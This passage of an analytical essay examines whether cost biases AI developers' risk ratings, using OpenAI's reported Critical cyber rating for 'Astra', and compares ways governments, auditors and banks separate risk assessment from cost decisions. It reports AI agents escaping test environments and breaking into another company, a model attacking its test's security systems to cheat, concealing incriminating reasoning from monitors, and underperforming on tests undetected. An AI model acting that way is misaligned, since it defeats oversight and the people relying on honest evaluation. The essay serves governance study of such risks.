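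On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a rating that would require more expensive mitigations. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government about the delay to Astra's release.

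OpenAI now required security controls for internal work on Astra, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. If a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, a significant number of paused projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

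This was milder than a complete halt, because OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that allow work on a Critical model to continue. It announced its new controls together with the possible rating, so work that met them could go on. The controls may well have been good, but a company that sets its own conditions for resuming work also has some control over how burdensome the rating is.

OpenAI's statements about why it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks differ slightly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article also reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. The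 two statements are compatible if the incident prompted the pause and the rating prompted some of the later controls.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the score overstated Astra's ability, because the model had apparently learned about some old flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it recalled.

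OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts then gave it the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without their advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took no more than 12 hours to gain control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

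OpenAI could have found grounds to stop at High. Part of the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not many. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the Elite ones. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published these results and still rated the model Critical.

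Later evidence supports the rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real attack would be harder. AISI still considers the result consistent with a Critical rating. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's abilities, though it doesn't show why the company chose to report them.

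### Why OpenAI gave the higher rating

The simplest explanation is that the framework worked. OpenAI had defined Critical in advance, its tests suggested that a model might qualify, and it slowed down. The 7 August announcement supports this explanation better than the 1 September one. In August the evidence was still preliminary, and OpenAI could have kept the High rating while it ordered further tests, as an electricity company might keep using an old tsunami estimate during a review. By September it had working attacks that would have made a High rating hard to defend, and the reporting model predicts that even a biased assessor will be honest about the most dangerous models.

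Another explanation is that the Hugging Face break-in had made a low rating riskier for OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. American lawmakers were calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks*. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High and the model had then broken into another company, few people would have excused the rating as an honest mistake.

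Suppose a Critical rating costs $300 million more than a High one. Before the break-in, OpenAI might have estimated a 10% chance that a mistaken High rating would lead to a scandal costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Afterwards, it might have put the chance at 20% and the cost at $4 billion, because regulators and customers would be less forgiving. The expected loss would be $800 million, and a company that cared only about money would choose Critical.

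The break-in also made the extra cost of the rating smaller, though still large, because OpenAI had to secure its research systems anyway. After the break-in, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools. After the release, it also monitored customers' use of Astra with tools, and it says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

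This explanation is compatible with the first one, because a framework can work partly by making a low rating embarrassing. But it suggests OpenAI might be less cautious when there has been no recent incident. A similar rating at such a time would be better evidence that the framework alone was enough.

A developer can also avoid the cost of a pause by judging that its safeguards are sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, responding to the same events, said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. The article also notes that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, but its claim was an estimate of residual risk, and the cost of a pause can bias that kind of estimate downward too.

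A high cyber rating could also help OpenAI sell its products, because companies that want to find their own security flaws have a reason to buy the model that is best at finding them. OpenAI offers vetted defenders fewer restrictions through Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the share of demonstration-attack requests that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that running tests repeatedly under different conditions to get higher scores was "better for their marketing" (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026), though they were talking about test scores in general, not the Critical rating.

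Sales are probably the weakest of the three explanations. OpenAI could have advertised the same scores with a High rating and avoided most of the delay. The Critical rating also led it to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, so many customers the rating might have impressed could not buy them. Still, the prospect of sales to defenders would have made the rating less unwelcome than a Critical rating for biological weapons, because the dangerous ability there has a much smaller legitimate market.

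### The decision to release Astra

When OpenAI could release Astra depended on whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough, not on the Critical rating. A finding that they did not would have meant a longer delay. OpenAI said on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, and released the model two days later.

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other tests gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also thought its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test with those safeguards off, as Axios reports.

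Other results were less reassuring. According to the system card, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. It could also do badly on a test without being noticed when instructed to. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

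*GPT-6 Astra*, a critique of the system card, accepts the Critical rating but argues that several of the card's claims about alignment and about what the model cannot do are unjustified. If cost influenced OpenAI's assessment, it is more likely to have influenced these claims than the rating. OpenAI had clear definitions and working attacks to guide the capability rating, but much less evidence of how well a new monitoring system would perform against a model that might learn to avoid it. The September correction could equally be a sign of honesty, since OpenAI made it publicly and dated it.

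### Astra's ratings for biology and self-improvement

OpenAI gave Astra lower ratings in the other two areas it tracks. If the cost of mitigations had biased these ratings downward, one would expect the next level up to require expensive mitigations.

| Area | Astra's rating | What the next level would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | There is no higher level |
| Biology and chemistry | High | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model |
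| AI self-improvement | Below High | Security controls that Astra already needed because of its other ratings |

The self-improvement rating is less suspicious than it first looks. OpenAI requires only security controls at the High level, so a High rating would have added almost nothing to its safeguard costs. Safeguards become a problem at the Critical level. A company can buy filters and monitors to make cyberattacks harder, but it is much less clear what it could buy to make a self-improving AI system safe.

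OpenAI might have had reasons to avoid a High rating other than the direct cost of safeguards. Its framework describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so the rating could alarm the public and bring the company closer to a rating that would stop development.

The evidence for the rating is mixed. In one test, Astra had to find and fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. It scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below OpenAI's threshold. The other tests covered tasks such as training a small language model on a single chip, and OpenAI notes that success on them doesn't show that a model could run a full-scale training project. The High threshold depends on how much help researchers get compared with 2024, but none of the five tests measured how much faster they worked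 with Astra.

Before it assessed Astra, OpenAI also dropped a test that it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was based on 20 past problems at the company. It did so partly because some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. Unsolvable problems lower a model's score, so a company that wanted low scores would have had a reason to keep them.

Biology is a better test of the bias, because a Critical rating there would have been expensive. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests. It came closest in predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

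Three of these tests were new. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the two tests it was retiring. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%. Changing the tests therefore doesn't seem to have lowered Astra's rating.

The thresholds are more open to doubt. OpenAI based the thresholds for the new tests partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and expects to change them. Nobody can say with much confidence that a model that scores 0.7 on the coronavirus test is safe and one that scores 0.8 is dangerous. If a future model exceeds a threshold and OpenAI then raises the threshold, outsiders should ask whether the experts recommended the change before they saw the model's score.

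### Why these cases can't measure the bias

Anthropic and OpenAI have each accepted a costly rating, but two cases are too few to tell us much about bias. If an unbiased company would accept such a rating in 80% of close cases and a biased one in 50%, the chance of two acceptances in a row would be 64% without bias and 25% with it. Someone who started out thinking bias and no bias equally likely should then put the chance of no bias at about 72%. A single close case that went the other way would lower this to 51%. Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold might be such a case, but we don't know what an unbiased assessor would have decided.

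This calculation tests only whether a bias exists. Measuring its size would require paired ratings like those of the German banks. No AI company has had its assessors rate a model twice, once when a high rating would have expensive consequences and once when it would not. AISI tested Astra separately, but it reported what the model could do on one simulated network and did not fully rate it under OpenAI's framework.

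The known cases are also a skewed sample. A company that gives a costly rating has to announce it and explain the delay, and journalists write about it. If cost lowers a rating, the public may see only a system card with a score below a threshold. Critics look for suspiciously low ratings, but they mostly find the ones with disputed wording, and they can't examine models that a company uses only internally and doesn't write about.

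Both companies also accepted these ratings when the extra cost was lower than it might have been, because Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance and OpenAI was already securing its systems after a break-in. Neither case involved the kind of rating that worried Karnofsky, which could have stopped Anthropic's development for years.

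## Separating those who estimate risk from those who pay for safeguards

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive usually has the final say on both how dangerous a model is judged to be and how much to spend on safeguards. Governments and banks have tried giving these two decisions to different people. How well this protects risk estimates from bias depends partly on who controls the estimator's budget and career.

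### Assessment and management as separate tasks

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported on how federal agencies should judge the risks of toxic substances. It distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of it reaches people and how large the resulting risk is. Managers decide what to do about the risk and may consider cost and politics.

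The chemical industry had wanted a central scientific panel to take over the assessments. The committee rejected this, partly because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. It recommended that agencies keep assessment and management distinct in their reasoning and documents, and write guidelines in advance for assumptions that science can't settle. Such a guideline could have specified how the pathologists who read the dioxin slides should count borderline growths.

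A second Council committee addressed a different problem in 2009. Some assessments took many years and then didn't help managers choose between their options. The committee advised agencies to list the options first and design the assessment to compare them, without letting managers influence the result. AI evaluators need similar guidance. For example, a test of how much a model helps novices may be of little use to a company deciding whether to give the model to vetted laboratories.

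Europe went further than the 1983 committee and put food-safety assessors in a separate organisation. During the BSE epidemic, Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers. The government repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe, but in March 1996 it announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human disease. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. It found that officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction.

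The EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. Its panels of scientists estimate risks, and the European Commission and member states decide what to do about them. The EU budget funds EFSA, and many panel members work for universities or public research institutes, so the officials who would have to impose a ban have little control over the scientists' careers.

EFSA can reach unwelcome conclusions. In 2021 its experts concluded that they could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, safe to eat because they could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it in food the next year. EFSA's conclusion is evidence of independence, but not of greater accuracy. EFSA also depends on industry for much of its data, because manufacturers seeking approval for a pesticide pay for the safety studies. Since 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission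 such studies, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable one. Evaluators at an AI developer could use a similar rule, since they may rely on test results from the colleagues who trained the model.

### Standards that ignore cost

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national limits for common air pollutants without considering the cost of compliance. The Act requires the limits to be "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Trucking companies and other businesses argued that the agency should also weigh cost, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). States may consider cost afterwards, when they choose how to meet a limit.

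EPA staff estimate the health effects, and a committee of outside scientists reviews their work. The agency's administrator, whom the president can dismiss, then sets the limit. Some of the businesses suspected that the agency was secretly considering cost. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the limit, not to change the law. But it would be hard to prove if the administrator had only favoured studies that supported a less costly limit.

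The dispute over ozone shows how cost can still affect a safety limit when outside scientists assess the risk. In 2008 the EPA set the limit at 75 parts per billion, although the scientists had recommended 60 to 70. In 2010 it proposed a limit within that range, at an estimated cost of $19–90 billion a year. President Obama asked it to withdraw the proposal in September 2011, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens. The limit stayed at 75 until 2015, when the EPA lowered it to 70. But the scientists had not changed their advice to suit the president, so the public could see that the limit of 75 was weaker than they recommended.

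A limit that ignores cost is also hard to define. If even small amounts of a pollutant do some harm, only a limit of zero removes the risk, and any other limit requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Officials may have cost in mind when making it. An AI developer that promised to ignore cost in its risk ratings would face the same difficulty when deciding how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful".

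### The Pentagon's independent cost office

The Pentagon uses separate estimators for costs rather than risks, but the incentive is similar. A programme office that wants approval for a new weapon has a reason to expect it to be cheap. RAND researchers found in 2006 that completed weapons programmes had cost 46% more on average than estimated at the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and the number of weapons bought.

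The Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) makes independent cost estimates for major defence programmes. Congress created it in 2009 from an older cost group. CAPE's director needs Senate confirmation and reports to the defence secretary, so the military service that wants the weapon doesn't control the director's career. Senior acquisition officials decide whether the programme goes ahead.

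The Sentinel nuclear missile is an extreme example of how the estimates can differ. In 2015 the Air Force expected it to cost about $62 billion. CAPE estimated at least $85 billion the following year, and the Pentagon approved the programme using that figure, the bottom of CAPE's range. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate was about $141 billion. The Air Force's figure was 56% below this and CAPE's was 40% below it. (The comparison is rough, because the plans and the price basis changed, and the missile is not finished.)

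CAPE's estimate was better but still far too low. The office had no obvious reason to want a low figure, and it had warned that its estimate was very uncertain because the United States had not developed such a missile for decades. CAPE was independent of the Air Force, but nobody had the data needed for a reliable estimate. The range it gave was honest about this uncertainty, but also let officials choose the lowest figure without disputing CAPE's work.

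AI developers have the same problem with new abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring is expensive, so cost may have made OpenAI more willing to accept the low estimate, but there is no direct evidence of that. A separate team with the same tests might have made the same mistake.

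### Aviation regulators and bank risk officers

After the Nimrod inquiry found that nobody had properly examined the fire hazard, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Senior commanders, known as duty holders, assess the risks to life in their own fleets and are personally accountable for them. The authority writes the rules and audits the fleets against them. It is separate from the commanders who need the aircraft, but it is part of the Ministry of Defence, which funds it. Its military staff may later return to a service they have criticised.

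There is little evidence of how well this works. The forces retired the Nimrod and the Harrier jump jet within about 15 months of the authority's creation, so any fall in accidents could have had other causes. People who have to keep aircraft flying also still make the first estimate of risk. That may be sensible, because they know the aircraft best, but the authority then has to notice when they are too optimistic.

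Large American banks with stronger and more independent risk functions before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013). Banks scored higher on the study's index of strength and independence if their chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

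The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans. Using the previous year's score helps establish which came first, but a new chief executive who disliked risk could promote the risk officer one year and cut lending the next. The study also measured how much risk banks took, not how accurately they estimated it. It therefore supports giving risk officers more authority, but doesn't establish that this would correct estimates like those of the German banks.

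A risk officer without that authority can be easy to remove. The British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in the winter of 2004–05. He said he was dismissed for warning that the bank was growing too fast, which the bank denied. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, his successors knew that the executives they were supposed to challenge could end their careers at the bank.

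### Reporting lines at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both developers employ people to question low risk ratings, but most of these reviewers report to the executives who would have to pay for more safeguards if the ratings were raised.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates the risk | Internal experts, with criticism from colleagues | Staff who compile the test results, then the Safety Advisory Group |
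| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who provides resources | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees their allocation | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who approves changes to the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a designee, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
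| Who oversees the decision | The board and the trust, which usually learn of it after approval | A board committee, which can review it, and the board, which can reverse it |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy, approving decisions about development and release, and judging whether the risk assessment is adequate. These are largely management tasks in the National Research Council's sense. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person in charge of the policy also had a large stake in the company and its research.

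Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This protects someone who sees a broken rule better than someone who thinks an estimate is too low, since a low estimate may not break any rule.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's finances. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the trustees were to have no financial stake in the company and eventually to choose most of its board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But the company usually doesn't need the trust's approval to proceed. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. They also suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for its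 safety goals, which would make it harder for executives to underfund that work.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for choosing safeguards, but the same group also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Members who have to consider disruption when they recommend safeguards may find it hard to ignore when they make that decision.

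The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent of the chief executive. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, the committee is part of the Foundation and covers safety practices across the organisation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 that the committee could stop a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. This is a stronger power than reviewing decisions, but the committee still depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows about a model.

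For the purposes of EU law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks. Those directors have legal duties that an advisory group doesn't, but a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors.

In July 2026, OpenAI also merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

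The dispute over separation is partly about what counts as a team. Assessors who work alongside researchers may learn sooner what a model can do. But if they share a senior manager with the people training it, that manager has to choose between accepting a cautious rating and keeping the training on schedule.

OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs would deliberately create more disagreement. After a team argues in writing that a run is safe, someone else writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate, and the team has to respond, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the argument, and each can veto the run. The dissent resembles the exercise that narrowed the gap between opposing sides in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment, but there people listed the weaknesses in their own case,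 while here someone else lists them. That person may be more willing to find weaknesses, provided that the training team's managers don't decide whether that person gets promoted.

Three vetoes may offer no more protection than one if all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken test. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous run, the chance that at least one would stop it is about 66%. With a shared mistaken test, that chance could be as low as 30%. OpenAI's guidelines also make safety part of performance reviews for the leaders of training runs, which gives those leaders a reason to be careful but also a reason to play down incidents that would count against them. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and is still working on a framework to codify them.

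### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create the risk and have to control it. The second is risk specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board rather than to the chief executive.

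For example, a research team might conclude that a model can't help a novice make a weapon. A second-line specialist would question whether the tests were hard enough. An internal auditor would later check whether the specialist had seen all the results, and whether executives had changed the conclusion after learning what safeguards would cost. In a 2023 paper on internal audit, Schuett argues that auditors could find weak risk practices and give the board information that doesn't come through senior management. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors.

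OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a second line, but it also helps make the decisions a second line would be expected to challenge. Anthropic reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The Nimrod project team did well in such audits. An auditor looking for bias caused by mitigation costs would need to compare drafts of a risk assessment and ask why each estimate changed.

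Many banks had three lines of defence before 2008, but a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that these had created a false sense of security. The lines had become blurred, and the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those meant to control them. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that this difference in status matters, since their index measured the seniority and pay of risk officers and not simply whether a bank had one.

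### Lost information, ignored warnings and false alarms

Assessors who work too far from a project may miss what everyone on it knows, such as that a model does much better with a certain tool or that a fault in a test lowered its score. Anthropic reduces this problem by showing its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if something is missing. Before July 2026 it had promised to show the reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive. Secrecy can therefore limit internal criticism even when nobody intends it to.

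Decision-makers can also ignore a separate assessor. OpenAI's leaders can proceed without the Safety Advisory Group, and President Obama overrode the EPA on ozone. The estimate is still worth having if the executives must record it and explain why they went ahead. A board could then tell whether an executive disagreed about the danger or accepted it. Without that record, executives have an incentive to ask for a lower estimate to avoid appearing to ignore a warning.

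People who don't pay for safeguards may overstate the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It is worth buying if the loss is at least 10% likely. An assessor who would lose their job after a missed danger, but suffer nothing after a false alarm, might want the safeguard even if the loss were only 1% likely, and could get it by reporting 10%. A company can discourage this by recording false alarms as well as missed dangers. This would help less with estimates of rare attacks.

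Making the assessor pay for the safeguard would bring back the original bias. It would be better to let the research team dispute the assessor's estimate in writing and to send both estimates to the board. The board would then see what the researchers know and how far their estimate differs from that of an assessor who doesn't report to them.

### Shared equity and a shared race

Even assessors with their own budget may own shares in the company and so still care about its costs. In the simple reporting model, an assessor who cares about a $500 million cost as much as the company does hides any risk estimate up to 22.4 percentage points above the threshold. If separation cut that concern to a tenth, the range of hidden estimates would still be 7.1 points wide, because its width is proportional to the square root of the assessor's concern. Concern would have to fall to a hundredth to cut the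 range to a tenth.

Owning shares in the developer probably biases an evaluator more when a rating could stop development than when it would only require better filters. If an evaluator owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion, a $500 million safeguard would reduce the value of those shares by about $5,000, which is unlikely to outweigh the evaluator's conscience or concern for their reputation. A long halt that halved the company's value would cost the evaluator $2.5 million, which is a serious conflict of interest.

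Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, a condition that employees who own shares could not meet. OpenAI has begun a similar experiment with outsiders, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that includes rules on conflicts of interest. Even the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee can stop a release, received about 26% of OpenAI in the company's 2025 restructuring, so a long halt would reduce the money available for the Foundation's charitable work.

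The race between developers can influence even people who own no shares. A trustee or internal auditor who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has a reason to hope that the risk is low, because a high estimate might lead to a pause that they think would make the world less safe. They could record their estimate of the danger from the company's own model before considering its competitors, but if they already fear the consequences of a pause, that estimate may still be too low.

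## Outside assessors: who chooses them, pays them and gives them access

An outside assessor who owns no shares in an AI developer may still depend on it for the next contract or for permission to see the model. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors approved a company's accounts more often when they imagined that the company had hired them.

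In the simple reporting model, an assessor who cares as much as the company does about avoiding the cost of a $500 million safeguard hides estimates up to 22.4 percentage points above the threshold. An outsider who would lose only a $2 million contract hides estimates up to 1.4 points above it, if the penalty for distortion is the same. But a small firm whose work nobody checks might face a penalty only a hundredth as large, and it would then hide estimates up to 14 points above the threshold. Hiring an outsider may therefore achieve little unless somebody also checks the outsider's work.

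### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

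Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
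- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

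The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
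| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than repeat checks found a reading within the limit | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |
| All pollutants: average understatement by auditors | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, as the reporting model predicts. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges repeated the readings, they found that 59% did. The gap shows that the bunching did not arise mainly from plants cleaning their emissions only as much as the law demands.

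In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked for a plant in the new scheme, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Plants with assigned auditors also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore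 stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. There were too few plants to test each separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme. But the researchers did not assign the bonus or the recent checks at random.

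They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats some of their readings. An assigned auditor who is paid less than the measurements cost still has a reason to make up the readings.

### What the rules require of AI developers

None of the main rules for AI developers provides for assigning assessors at random or paying them from a central fund. The strongest requirement for outside assessment is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

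Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own staff. A developer is exempt if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption has a weakness, because the developer makes the safety comparison itself, and a biased risk estimate could remove the outside check that might have corrected it.

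California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, was amended to follow SB 53 closely. Its main additions are a new state oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

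*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The promises are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

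| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Whether the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, which has to explain its choice | Normally the developer | Enough of the model and related information for a proper evaluation | Depends on confidentiality terms; the developer sends available outside reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No right to publish; the developer discloses the assessor's involvement |
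| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No right to publish |
| US accord | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | Not covered by the December deadlines | Not covered by the December deadlines |

In all four cases the developer chooses its own assessor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The EU code adds some protection. After a model's release, signatories must give suitable outside researchers free access to test it and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided that the researchers follow certain rules. But these tests come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

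### METR's reviews of Anthropic

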